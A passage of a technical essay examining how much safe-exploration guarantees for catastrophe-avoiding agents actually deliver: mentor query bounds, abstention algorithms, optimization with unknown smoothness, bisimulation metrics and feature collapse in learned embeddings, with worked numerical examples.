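An agent that sees every payoff can rule out about half of the remaining candidates in each round, so it needs about 2t rounds to find the special ball in a group of 4ᵗ. It loses payoff in the meantime. The search then continues, because the next group contains a slightly better ball among far more candidates.

An infinite set under the discrete metric fails this test, because a ball of radius less than 1 contains only its centre. But every finite space passes, including the dial with 1,000 settings under the discrete metric, where the Lipschitz assumption is vacuous. So passing the test doesn't show that an assumption rules anything out. It doesn't show that learning is safe either, because the theorem concerns average regret, and an agent that tries the centre of every ball will eventually try a fatal one.

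### What supervision costs

An agent with a mentor can avoid trying fatal options, but it pays for the covering number in queries. In the mentor algorithm described earlier, the agent asks for help when no recorded situation with the proposed action lies within ε. Plaut and colleagues recommend ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) for a run of T steps in n dimensions. Leaving out constants and some other factors, the journal paper then bounds the expected number of queries by

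T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

and the total regret by T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table works these out for a million steps. The last row uses 768 coordinates, a common length for the embeddings that language models produce.

| Dimensions n | Threshold ε | (1/ε)ⁿ | Queries in 1,000,000 steps | Regret factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.285 | 285,000 | 534,000 | 0.534 |
| 768 | 0.982 | 982,000 | 991,000 | 0.991 |

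Dividing the query bound by T gives T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is also the regret factor. Extra dimensions therefore weaken the guarantee on both queries and regret. With 768 coordinates, the bound allows the agent to ask for help on 99 steps out of 100, and the regret factor is still almost 1. To bring both figures down to 0.1, the run would have to last 10⁴ steps for n = 1, 10²² for n = 10 and 10¹⁵³⁸ for n = 768.

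The covering number enters the bound in two ways. The default learner proposes actions after training on k queries, and over T steps it makes roughly T/k wrong proposals. Each costs at most L · ε, so regret can vanish only if k is much larger than ε · T. A large ε therefore requires a lot of training. A small ε requires up to about (1/ε)ⁿ queries in unfamiliar situations. If the agent can afford Q queries in total, ε cannot be smaller than about Q^(−1/n), and Q then has to exceed T · Q^(−1/n). Solving for Q gives

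Q > T^(n/(n+1)).

For ten dimensions and a million steps, that is 285,000 queries. With this argument, no other choice of ε and k gives a lower number, but a designer can accept more queries to reduce regret. For n = 1, the earlier bound that Plaut and colleagues prove in the conference paper gives 100,000 queries and a regret factor of 0.01.

In the journal paper, Plaut and colleagues call their rates "only barely sublinear" for large n and attribute this to the need to cover the space. They note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for environments where the agent can recover from every error, so the exponent isn't specific to catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting the agent with a set of recorded situations would help considerably, since the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space through queries.

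The table leaves out factors that weaken the regret bound further: L, the dimension d of the class of mentor rules, and the logarithm of T. With L = d = 1 and every remaining constant set to 1, the regret after a million steps is at most 0.032 × 13.8 = 0.44 for n = 1. That limits the extra probability of catastrophe to 44 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 10¹⁴ steps. For n = 10 the same calculation gives 7.4, which doesn't limit the probability because it exceeds 1.

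The query bound also contains the diameter of the set of situations, raised to the power n. A ten-dimensional unit cube has a diagonal of √10, and (√10)¹⁰ = 100,000. If the situations include opposite corners of the cube, the covering part of the bound is 100,000 × 285,000, many times the number of steps. So the 534,000 in the table applies only if all the situations lie within distance 1 of one another.

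### Learning without a mentor

An agent with nobody to ask must instead make some mistakes or miss some opportunities. Liaw and Plaut presented a guarantee for this case in May 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. At each step the agent sees a situation, described by n numbers, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing means following a policy that already works in familiar situations, and it gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

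The Lipschitz assumption applies to the average reward from committing, with a known constant L and the ordinary distance. The origin represents a completely familiar situation, where committing has a positive reward. At a distance R from the origin, the average loss from committing is therefore at most L · R.

The paper's two impossibility theorems limit how boldly and how cautiously an agent can behave. Suppose the situations come from a distribution in which their average distance from the origin is infinite, and the reward for committing in situation x is 1 − L · ‖x‖. An agent that always commits on its first step then has infinite expected regret, because the expected loss on that step alone is infinite. Many standard algorithms fail here because they begin by trying every action once.

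The other theorem, described near the beginning, is about situations that all lie far from the origin. Let their distance be T, and let L = 1. Committing there gives 1 under the first reward function and 1 − T under the second. An agent that never commits loses T under the first function, while an agent that commits even once loses T − 1 under the second. If a coin toss decides which function is true, every agent loses at least (T − 1)/2 on average.

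Liaw and Plaut therefore let the agent experiment only near the origin. The algorithm needs L, the noise level and the number of steps T, and it works as follows:

1. It divides the space into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)) and marks as trusted every cube that touches the ball of radius ln T around the origin.
2. If the present situation lies outside the trusted cubes, the agent abstains.
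3. If it lies inside one, the agent takes the average reward from its earlier commitments in that cube. It adds a margin for noise, which shrinks as the commitments accumulate, and a margin for how much the reward can vary within the cube.
4. If the total is negative, committing is harmful on average in that cube, and the agent abstains there from then on.
5. Otherwise the agent commits, observes the reward and updates the average.

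Inside the trusted region, the agent commits until the evidence shows harm. Its safety comes from the limit on the distance. With L = 1 and a million steps, the radius is 13.8, so a commitment loses at most about 14 on average. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in every run, because a long enough run can make up for any fixed loss. Their guarantee therefore suits mistakes that cause large losses better than errors that nobody can repair.

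The covering number returns as the number of trusted cubes. For a million steps there are about 2,800 cubes in one dimension, 600,000 in two and 44 million in three. In each cube it visits, the agent has to commit at least once before it can conclude that committing there is harmful. The regret bound, without constants, is

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · p,

where p is the probability that a situation lies farther than ln T from the origin. The first term covers mistakes inside the trusted region. The second, the tail term, covers the good opportunities the agent misses by abstaining outside it.

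An agent that always abstains never does any harm and has a regret of at most T, since it can miss a reward of at most 1 per step. The guarantee is useful only if its bound is lower than that. With every constant set to 1 and the tail term ignored, this requires

T ≥ (ln T)^((n+1)(n+2)).

For n = 1, this holds from about T = 2 × 10⁷, apart from runs of a few steps, where the formula means little. For n = 2 it takes about 10²⁰ steps, and for n = 3 about 10³⁹. After a million steps in one dimension, the bound is still 1.9 million, almost twice the most that an agent could lose by doing nothing. The algorithm may perform better than its bound, but a safety argument based on the theorem can rely only on the bound.

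The tail term can also shrink very slowly. If a situation lies farther than R from the origin with probability 1/R, then 7 per cent of situations lie outside the trusted region in a run of a million steps, and 4 per cent in a run of 10¹² steps. For any fixed distribution this share approaches zero as the run gets longer, so the agent can learn even in an unbounded space that no finite number of balls covers. It only has to act well where situations usually arise, not search the whole space for the best option.

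### A true assumption that is not enough

Theorem 4.1 of the conference paper, the negative result mentioned earlier, shows that there are obstacles even in one dimension. Local generalization holds on the line from 0 to 1 under the ordinary distance, but the mentor may switch actions arbitrarily often. Regret here is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues prove that for every algorithm whose rate of queries falls to zero, even one given L and the whole sequence of situations in advance, worst-case regret tends to 1 as the run gets longer. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

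The proof cuts the line into equal sections, and a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of the section, but between them it is lower by L times the distance to the nearest edge. With f sections, its lowest payoff is 1 − L/(2f), at the midpoint.

The payoffs satisfy local generalization because the mentor always takes the right action. The mentor acts differently only in other sections, and borrowing an action from one of them lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance to the edge. Both actions are equally good at the edges, so the right action can change from one section to the next without a jump in payoff. A query in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

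Each mistake lowers the chance of survival only slightly, so the number of sections matters. If there are as many sections as steps and L = 1, an agent that is wrong at the midpoint every time still survives with probability (1 − 1/(2T))^T, or about 61 per cent. With too few sections, the agent can ask about them all. Plaut and colleagues choose a number between the number of queries and the number of steps, which is about 10,000 sections for a million steps and 100 queries.

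The agent then has to guess in at least 9,900 sections and is wrong on about half of its steps there. When L = 1, a wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1/40,000. Over about 495,000 mistakes, these risks add up to 12.4, so the agent survives with probability about e^(−12.4), or four in a million.

This assumption has content, since it excludes every risk that changes faster than L allows. The covering number is small at any fixed radius, but the radius has to shrink as the run gets longer, because the permitted risk per step shrinks. Suppose an operator with L = 5 wants the total risk over a million steps to stay below 0.05. If mistakes can occur on every step, each step can add a risk of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing by L gives a radius of 10⁻⁸, and covering a smooth dial of length 1 then takes 50 million balls, fifty times as many as there are steps.

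Plaut and colleagues avoid this by restricting the mentor. In the construction, the mentor may follow any pattern of actions across the f sections, so the class of possible rules has a VC dimension of f, which grows without limit as the run gets longer. Under the earlier limits on VC or Littlestone dimension, a default learner makes few wrong proposals. The operator then only needs to limit the risk on the steps where those occur, and can use a much larger radius, such as the threshold of 0.001 in the first row of the table.

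So anyone who bases a safety argument on their guarantee has to justify a class of mentor rules as well as a metric and a constant. Suppose the mentor runs a machine at every setting of a smooth dial except those in one band. This mentor's rule belongs to the class of rules that switch between two actions at most twice, which has VC dimension 3. But if nobody can limit the number of bands in which the mentor would leave the machine off, the class of possible rules has infinite VC dimension, and Theorem 4.1 applies even though the dial distance and L are both correct.

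## Can the metric stay unknown to the algorithm?

Some optimization theorems apply to algorithms that don't know the metric, so they seem to contradict the rule that somebody has to fix it first. The algorithm searches for the highest value of an unknown function μ, such as the output of a machine at each setting. The theorems assume only that μ is smooth near its maximum under some distance, and the algorithm does almost as well as one that uses the best such distance. As shown earlier, the bare claim that some distance exists excludes nothing, so the guarantees get their content from a tree of cells that the designer supplies in advance.

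### Searching a tree of cells

*Optimistic Optimization of a Deterministic Function without the Knowledge of its Smoothness* (Munos, 2011) treats the case where every evaluation returns the exact value of μ. The algorithm starts with a rule for dividing the space into smaller and smaller cells. On a smooth dial from 0 to 1, the whole dial is the cell at level 0, its halves are the cells at level 1, its quarters are the cells at level 2, and so on. Each cell has one point where the algorithm evaluates μ, here the midpoint. To split a cell, the algorithm evaluates μ at the midpoints of its two halves.

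If the algorithm knew the distance ℓ, it could give each unsplit cell an upper bound, the value at the midpoint plus the largest distance from there to any point of the cell. It would then always split the cell with the highest bound. Without ℓ, Munos's algorithm, simultaneous optimistic optimization (SOO), tries to split every cell that would have the highest bound under some distance. It works in passes:

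1. It starts at the top of the tree and moves down one level at a time.
2. At each level it finds the unsplit cell with the highest value.
3. It splits that cell if its value is at least as high as the value of every cell it has already split in this pass.
4. After the lowest level, it starts a new pass.

A cap on the depth stops it from following one branch too far. When the evaluations run out, it returns the best point found.

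Suppose μ(x) = 1 − |x − 0.7|. SOO splits the dial and finds values of 0.55 at 0.25 and 0.95 at 0.75. It splits the right half first. In a later pass it splits the left half, because that is the only unsplit cell at that level, and then the cell from 0.5 to 0.75. After these four splits and nine evaluations, its best point is 0.6875, where μ is 0.9875.

The guarantee limits the gap between μ at the returned point and the maximum of μ. It rests on four assumptions:

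- ℓ is symmetric, and it is zero only between a point and itself. It may violate the triangle inequality.
- For at least one maximum x* and every x, μ(x*) − μ(x) ≤ ℓ(x, x*).
- Every point of a cell at level h lies within δ(h) of the cell's evaluation point, and δ(h) decreases with h.
- Every cell at level h contains a ball around its evaluation point whose radius is a fixed fraction of δ(h).

The second assumption imposes a Lipschitz condition only on pairs that include x*, so μ may jump between other points. The last two assumptions connect the distance to the tree, which the algorithm has.

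### Shuffling the labels

We can test how much SOO depends on the tree by keeping μ smooth but removing the tree's fit to it. Suppose first that a dial has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings, that the tree halves it twenty times, and that μ falls in proportion to distance along the dial from a single best setting. At each level, at most two cells have an upper bound that reaches the maximum, so at most 39 such cells lie above the lowest level. By Munos's argument, every pass splits at least one of them until SOO has found the best setting. Each pass splits at most 20 cells, so SOO needs at most 780 splits, or 1,561 evaluations.

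Suppose we now shuffle the labels of the settings at random, and the algorithm halves the dial by the new labels. μ is still exactly as smooth as before under the dial distance between the old labels. But whichever new label an algorithm tries, it gets a random one of the values it has not yet seen. After 1,561 evaluations, any algorithm that sees only labels and values has about a 0.15 per cent chance of having found the best setting.

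The third assumption no longer helps after the shuffle. Two settings with neighbouring new labels can come from opposite ends of the old dial, so δ(h) hardly shrinks until each cell contains a single setting.

*Black-box optimization of noisy functions with unknown smoothness* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2015) describes the tree as the only prior information its algorithm has. It also gives the opposite extreme, where the first split separates x* from all other points and any function is trivial to optimize. That tree is the counterpart of d_f, because building it requires knowing the answer. It also fails the earlier test of moving the hazard, because the designer would have to draw a different tree if the maximum moved.

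### Smoothness without a distance

Grill and colleagues argue that the distance serves only to link the function to the tree, and they remove it. Their single assumption is that there are numbers ν > 0 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, at every level h,

μ(x) ≥ μ(x*) − ν · ρʰ for every x in the cell that contains x*.

With ν = 1 and ρ = 1/2, for example, the function stays within 0.125 of its maximum throughout the level-3 cell around the maximum. On an infinite tree, the assumption excludes some functions even if we can choose ν and ρ freely. One example is 1/ln x near zero on the halving tree, which falls too fast as x moves away from zero. On a finite dial, every function satisfies the assumption if ν is large enough, as was true of the Lipschitz assumption with a large enough L.

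Their algorithm, parallel optimistic optimization (POO), handles noisy evaluations. It runs many copies of an older algorithm, HOO, which needs ν and ρ as inputs. Each copy uses a different ρ and computes an upper bound for every cell by adding a margin for noise and ν · ρʰ to the average observed value. A copy with too small a ρ gets stuck near a local maximum, and one with too large a ρ wastes evaluations. POO returns one of the points evaluated by the copy with the best average result. Its expected loss after n evaluations is within a factor of about √(ln n) of what the best-tuned copy would achieve.

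Shang, Kaufmann and Valko (2019), in *General parallel optimization without a metric*, point out a gap in the argument. POO needs a subroutine with low regret when the tree alone defines smoothness, and it was unknown whether HOO qualifies. They prove the required guarantee for another subroutine, HCT.

POO also needs upper limits on ν and ρ. Grill and colleagues suggest raising these limits slowly as evaluations accumulate, but the guarantee then starts only once the limits have passed the true values. Since the user doesn't know them, the user can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet. That is tolerable in a long search for good settings, but a safety argument has to cover the first step too.

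Sometimes one can prove that a tree fits. In *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards*, Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues (2019) plan sequences of actions using a tree in which each cell contains the sequences that share their first h actions. Rewards lie between 0 and R, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1. Whatever follows the shared actions can therefore change the total by at most γʰ · R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and 50 shared actions, that is about 0.05 R. One can derive this bound without examining the hazard, but the smoothness comes from giving later events less weight. If a catastrophe at step 51 wipes out every later reward, the score falls by at most about 0.05 R, so one can infer little about the risk of catastrophe from the smoothness of the score.

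### Estimating L when the distance is known

Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu (2011), in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant*, leave less unknown. Their options are the points of a unit cube, and the distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Only L is missing. On a one-dimensional dial, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It divides the dial into m bins of equal width and tries E random points in each.
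2. It computes the average payoff in each bin. The largest difference between neighbouring bins, divided by the bin width, is an estimate of L, to which the algorithm adds a margin for noise.
3. It uses the result to choose a new number of bins, and then runs a standard bandit algorithm that treats each bin as one option.

Over T steps, the algorithm's total regret is of order L^(1/3) · T^(2/3), the best possible order even for an algorithm that is given L. To prove this, Bubeck and colleagues assume that the slope of the payoff function changes by at most M per unit of distance. Averaging over a bin can hide a short steep stretch, but this limit makes steep stretches long enough to show up in the averages. The algorithm doesn't use M, but M determines how many steps it takes before the bound has the right order. If M = L, one choice of the algorithm's parameters takes about 44,000 steps.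 Another choice, which makes the remaining error terms shrink faster, takes about 10⁵⁷ steps.

### What it costs not to know the smoothness

Locatelli and Carpentier (2018), in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits*, leave more of the distance unknown. They assume that μ(x*) − μ(x) is at most |x* − x|^α, with an unknown exponent α. On a line, |x − y|^α is a metric when α is at most 1, so without α, the algorithm has only a family of possible metrics.

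Whether this matters depends on how we score the learner. Simple regret, which the guarantees for SOO and POO use, counts only the shortfall of the final recommendation. A learner scored this way can adapt to α, with a guarantee that is worse by logarithmic factors. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfalls of all the trials, and Locatelli and Carpentier prove that no algorithm achieves the best possible order of cumulative regret for every α at once.

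*On Adaptivity in Active Sequential Learning* (Locatelli, 2021) gives the proof. To illustrate it, suppose a dial has a broad peak with a payoff of 0.75, and the payoff is 0.70 at 20 other places. One of those places may instead hide a narrow peak of 0.80. An algorithm tuned to smooth functions guarantees a regret of at most 200 when there is no hidden peak. Each visit to one of the 20 places adds 0.05 to the regret, so the algorithm can make at most 4,000 such visits, and at least one place gets no more than 200. If single observations have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 200 has a standard error of 0.07, so the algorithm can easily miss a bump of 0.1 there. Missing it adds at least 0.05 to the regret on every step, or about 50,000 over a million steps.

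Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, works out exactly how much not knowing α increases regret. An algorithm can achieve the best order of regret at one chosen α but must do worse at others. If it achieves the best order for Lipschitz functions (α = 1), its regret at α = 1/2 over a million steps is about 46,000 instead of 32,000, ignoring constants. Not knowing L also increases regret when nothing limits the curvature. Hadiji's lower bound implies that an algorithm with the best order of regret at L = 1 must have regret that grows with √L, whereas the regret of an algorithm that knows L grows only with the cube root of L. For L = 1,000, these factors are about 32 and 10.

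The same obstacle exists when situations arrive from outside and the agent chooses only the action, which is closer to the problem of an agent with a mentor. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) gives an example where known smoothness permits regret of order T^0.5, but a policy that is optimal for a smoother class must incur regret of at least order T^0.6183. For a million steps, that means about 5,100 instead of 1,000. *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) extends the impossibility to rewards that depend on a situation only through one weighted sum of its coordinates. It then achieves the best rate, up to logarithmic factors, for functions that are self-similar and whose smoothness lies in a known range. Self-similarity means, roughly, that the roughness visible at coarse scales continues at fine ones. A machine that runs perfectly except in one narrow fatal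 band clearly violates this condition, because the band can't be detected at coarse scales.

An algorithm can also make up for not knowing the metric if it knows the maximum payoff. Hadiji notes that Locatelli and Carpentier achieve full adaptation in this case. Safety problems often meet this condition, because an operator often knows that some setting carries no risk, which makes the highest probability of avoiding catastrophe 1. But the regret in these results still grows at least as fast as √T, which is on the order of 1,000 over a million steps, and that is too much when a single destroyed machine ends the run.

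### Exploration in the fatal band

All of these methods learn how smooth the function is by trying points, including bad ones. To apply them to the machine that is fatal at settings 400 to 410, we can place setting k at k/1,000 on the dial and score a run as 1 if the machine survives and 0 if it doesn't.

With Bubeck and colleagues' formulas and the slower of the two parameter choices, a run of a million steps begins with 867 trials in each of 17 bins, or 14,739 in all. The trials are spread evenly over the dial, so about 162 fall in the fatal band. Bubeck and colleagues count a loss of at most 1 per trial, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the total loss from this phase is small compared with a million steps. But if the machine can't be repaired, the first trial in the fatal band loses all the payoffs that would have followed.

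The algorithm also can't skip the band. Without trials there, every bin averages 1 and the measured slope is zero. With them, the bin from 353 to 411 averages about 0.81 while its neighbours average 1, which gives a slope of about 3.2. With the margin for noise, the estimate is 6.6, but the true constant is 1,000. The machine violates the curvature condition at this bin width, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a better estimate. An operator who used 6.6 with the earlier tolerance of 0.05 would certify every setting within 0.0075 of a harmless one. A query at 394 would then certify settings 400 and 401.

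SOO doesn't avoid the band either. The value a cell has to beat to be split resets at the start of each pass. Ignoring the cap on depth, every pass therefore splits a cell at the shallowest level that still has unsplit ones. The first four levels contain fifteen cells, so SOO splits them all within fifteen passes. One of those splits requires an evaluation at 0.40625, in the middle of the fatal band, whatever the machine's output is elsewhere. Without the distance, an algorithm can't rule out that a poor-looking cell contains the maximum, so it has to try cells everywhere.

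The guarantees for SOO and POO also concern a single good point. They would suit an operator who needs one setting for the machine and can test settings harmlessly. They don't certify the neighbours of that point, because the smoothness assumption doesn't limit jumps between other points.

### Mentors, simulators and near misses

For an unknown smoothness to be tolerable, the agent needs a way to learn about a fatal setting without running the machine there.

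A mentor can make it safe to gather the data for estimating L. If the operator could ask about any setting, the 14,739 trials would become 14,739 questions, and the 162 in the fatal band would do no damage. But the agent in Plaut and colleagues' paper can ask only about its present situation and never sees a payoff, so it can't estimate L this way. Even an operator who can ask about any setting needs some limit on how narrow a fatal band can be. Without a bound on L, finitely many queries on a continuous dial can't rule out a fatal band between the settings queried.

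Searching in a simulator avoids damage to the real machine. Bartlett and colleagues let their planner draw its samples from a model of the environment, where a crash wastes only computation. SOO and POO could run there without modification, but their guarantees would then apply only to the simulated machine. If the simulator omits a resonance at setting 500, a longer search won't find it.

Near misses help when some measurable quantity changes before the catastrophe. Suppose the machine breaks when the strain on a shaft reaches 1, and a sensor shows 0.6 at the present setting. The strain is rising by 5 per unit of dial distance, and an engineer knows that this slope changes by at most M = 100 per unit. At a distance r further along, the strain is at most

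0.6 + 5r + 50r²,

which stays below 1 for the next 52 settings. The operator can move part of the way, measure again and continue, without knowing L beforehand. With M = 100,000, the same readings would make only the next two settings safe. So the operator has replaced an assumption about L with one about M, and both use the marks on the dial as the distance. Bubeck and colleagues can leave M unknown because a wrong guess merely delays their bound, whereas an operator who underestimates M may break the shaft.

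## Can the metric come from a model or from data?

In most of the examples so far, a person defined the metric from something visible, such as the marks on a dial or the gear changes in a manual. This is hard to do for two camera images or two states of a chemical plant. A designer can instead calculate the distances from a model of how the system behaves, or let a neural network learn them from data. The calculation is circular if the model has to include the risk people want to find. A learned metric can avoid this, but current networks often place very different inputs close together.

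### Distances calculated from a model

A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that acts over time. In each state the agent picks an action, collects a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The value of a state is the most total reward the agent can expect to collect starting from it, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step of delay.

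Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, start from bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. This test is too strict for measured probabilities. If one state leads to a prize with probability 0.500 and another with probability 0.501, they are not bisimilar, although their values hardly differ. Ferns and colleagues therefore define a distance d between states s and s′:

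d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ · K_d(s, s′, a) ].

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s. K_d(s, s′, a) compares where the action leads from the two states. It is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that probability must move to turn one next-state distribution into the other. Two states are therefore close if their rewards are close and they lead to states that are close. (Ferns and colleagues suggest weights of 1 − γ on rewards and γ on transitions, which keep every distance at or below 1. Dividing their distance by 1 − γ gives the formula above, in the same units as value.)

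Because d appears on both sides of the equation, we solve it iteratively. We start with all distances at zero, compute the right-hand side, substitute the result for d, and repeat. The distances never decrease, and they approach the smallest solution. With γ = 0.9, after 44 rounds every distance differs from its final value by at most 1 per cent of the largest possible distance.

The value of a state is Lipschitz with constant 1 under this metric. To see why, let Vₙ(s) be the most reward an agent can expect in n steps from s, and let dₙ be the distance after n rounds. At n = 0 both are zero, so Vₙ changes by no more than dₙ between any two states. Suppose this holds for some n. If the agent takes the same action in s and s′, the totals over n + 1 steps differ by at most the difference in reward plus γ times the difference in the average of Vₙ over the next states. Moving probability between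 states changes that average by at most the amount moved times the distance dₙ it moves, so the totals differ by at most dₙ₊₁(s, s′). This bound still holds when the agent chooses its best action in each state. As n grows, Vₙ approaches the value and dₙ approaches d, so the value changes by no more than d between any two states.

Suppose a safe state gives a reward of 1 forever, a trap gives 0 forever, and γ = 0.9. Each state leads only to itself, so the equation becomes d = 1 + 0.9 · d, and the distance is 10. The safe state's value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and the trap's is 0, so the distance equals the difference in value.

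### When the trap is what must be found

Suppose that running the machine at setting x leads to the trap with probability f(x) and to the safe state otherwise, and that the immediate reward is the same at every setting. To turn the outcomes at x into the outcomes at y, a probability of |f(x) − f(y)| has to move across the distance of 10. Therefore

d(x, y) = 0.9 · 10 · |f(x) − f(y)| = 9 · |f(x) − f(y)|.

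Apart from the factor of 9, this is the induced pseudometric d_f. For the machine that is fatal at settings 400 to 410, settings 399 and 400 are 9 apart, while settings 1 and 1,000 are 0 apart. Calculating these distances requires the transition probabilities, which already contain the risk function.

An approximate model gives approximate risks directly, as the cruder device for d_f does, so the operator doesn't need a distance. If the model omits the trap entirely, all settings are at distance zero from each other, and the fatal ones count as familiar.

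Ferns and colleagues work with a "fixed, known" process and aim to shrink it. They group states that lie close together and plan in the smaller process. If every state in a group lies within ε of a chosen member, the group's value differs from that of any state in it by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε for γ = 0.9. This is useful to someone who has a trustworthy simulator with too many states to search. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extends the approach to continuous sets of states.

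Even with a known model, the calculation time grows with at least the fourth power of the number of states. Ferns and colleagues demonstrated the finite version on a grid of 25 cells. They also tried a shortcut that treats any two states that are not bisimilar as completely different when it compares next-state distributions. The shortcut ran 100 to 10,000 times faster, but at high discount factors, loosening the tolerance ε made it jump from grouping almost no states to grouping them all together.

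### Learned embeddings and feature collapse

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the distance between two such lists could serve as the metric. The features would have to be good enough for a nearest-neighbour oracle, the device that decides when an agent asks its mentor for help. The network needs no information about the hazard. If it was trained on ordinary photographs before the machine was built, it gives the same distances wherever the hazard lies, so it passes the test of moving the hazard. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes this approach, leaving the pretrained network unchanged and using no class labels. Across three network sizes, larger networks more clearly separated a familiar collection of small photographs from a similar but unfamiliar one.

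The main danger is feature collapse, which *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the mapping of different inputs to identical features. If a harmless situation and a fatal one collapse to the same point, the distance between them is zero, so no constant L makes the Lipschitz assumption true.

Ordinary training can cause collapse. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose features feed a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Once the network fits the data, the rest of the training objective penalizes the determinant of a matrix of similarities between training inputs. Ignoring noise, the determinant for two inputs with similarity k is 1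 − k², which is smallest when k = 1 and their features coincide. Training therefore pushes features together, and the features of unfamiliar inputs can end up among them.

In their main comparison, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested whether each method could distinguish such photographs from photographs of house numbers. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One method scored 0.498 with an unconstrained network and 0.959 with a network that limits distortion. The two networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain. The unconstrained network classified 93.6 per cent of familiar images correctly even though its distances were no better than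 chance at identifying unfamiliar ones, so high accuracy is not evidence that a network's distances are useful for this task.

Collapse is a particular problem if the network learns from the mentor. *Probabilistic Skip Connections* links it to neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier to give all inputs of one class nearly the same features. A network that learns to predict "run" or "leave off" would then approximate the mentor-action embedding on its training data. In a new situation, however, it can place the input only by its own prediction of the mentor's action. If the default learner uses the same features and wrongly outputs "run", those features are likely to lie close to those of recorded "run" situations, so the familiarity test accepts the mistake. The test protects the agent only if the test's errors differ from the default learner's.

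### Bounding distortion in both directions

The usual remedy for collapse is to require that the network h neither shrink nor stretch distances by too much:

c · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ C · ‖x − x′‖.

If the risk is Lipschitz with constant L under the distance between raw inputs, the lower bound makes it Lipschitz with constant L/c under the distance between features. The upper bound limits the number of queries by preventing the network from spreading similar inputs over a large region that the mentor would have to cover.

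One can obtain both bounds from a residual network, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Suppose g changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, where α is below 1. Each block then multiplies distances by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) gives the result for a chain of k such blocks:

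c = (1 − α)ᵏ and C = (1 + α)ᵏ.

Designers keep α small with spectral normalization, which divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, then multiplies them by a number below 1.

These bounds weaken quickly with depth. For α = 0.5 and ten blocks, c is about 0.001 and C is about 58, so an L of 5 for the inputs becomes 5,120 for the features. With a tolerance of 0.05, a query that finds zero risk certifies everything within 0.01 under the input distance, but only within about 0.00001 in feature space. Where the network stretches distances most, that feature-space radius corresponds to an input radius 59,049 times smaller than 0.01.

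In practice the bounds may not hold exactly. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that their method underestimates how much larger convolutions, the main layers of an image network, can stretch distances. They also found that batch normalization, a common rescaling step, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 unless the designer constrains it. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) enforces only the upper bound, on the last part of the network, and assumes that pretraining has kept the rest from collapsing. This leaves the lower bound, which matters more for a safety argument, unproved. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead presents a network whose designer sets both constants directly.

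Even exact bounds tie the learned metric to the distance between raw inputs, which for images means the differences in brightness between corresponding pixels. Shifting a picture slightly to one side changes many pixels, so the lower bound keeps the two pictures apart even though the danger is the same. A hairline crack in a shaft changes only a few pixels, so the upper bound keeps the cracked shaft close to the sound one even though the crack may be dangerous. Allowing a larger ratio C/c gives the network more freedom but weakens the guarantee by the same factor. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) derives limits on a network's error that grow with distance from the training data, but these too hold only under Lipschitz assumptions that someone has to supply.

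The experimental record is mixed. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that two-sided constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, but did not significantly improve detection on more complex tasks. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outputs themselves, so that they could calculate how uncertain a prediction should be. SNGP, which combines residual connections with spectral normalization, was one of the two methods, out of 17, that came closest to the true uncertainty. However, their inputs were rows of a table, and distances between rows are easier to interpret than distances between images. In an example by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP was properly uncertain away from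 the data after training on 1,000 points, but almost certain there after training on a million.

### How well detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs

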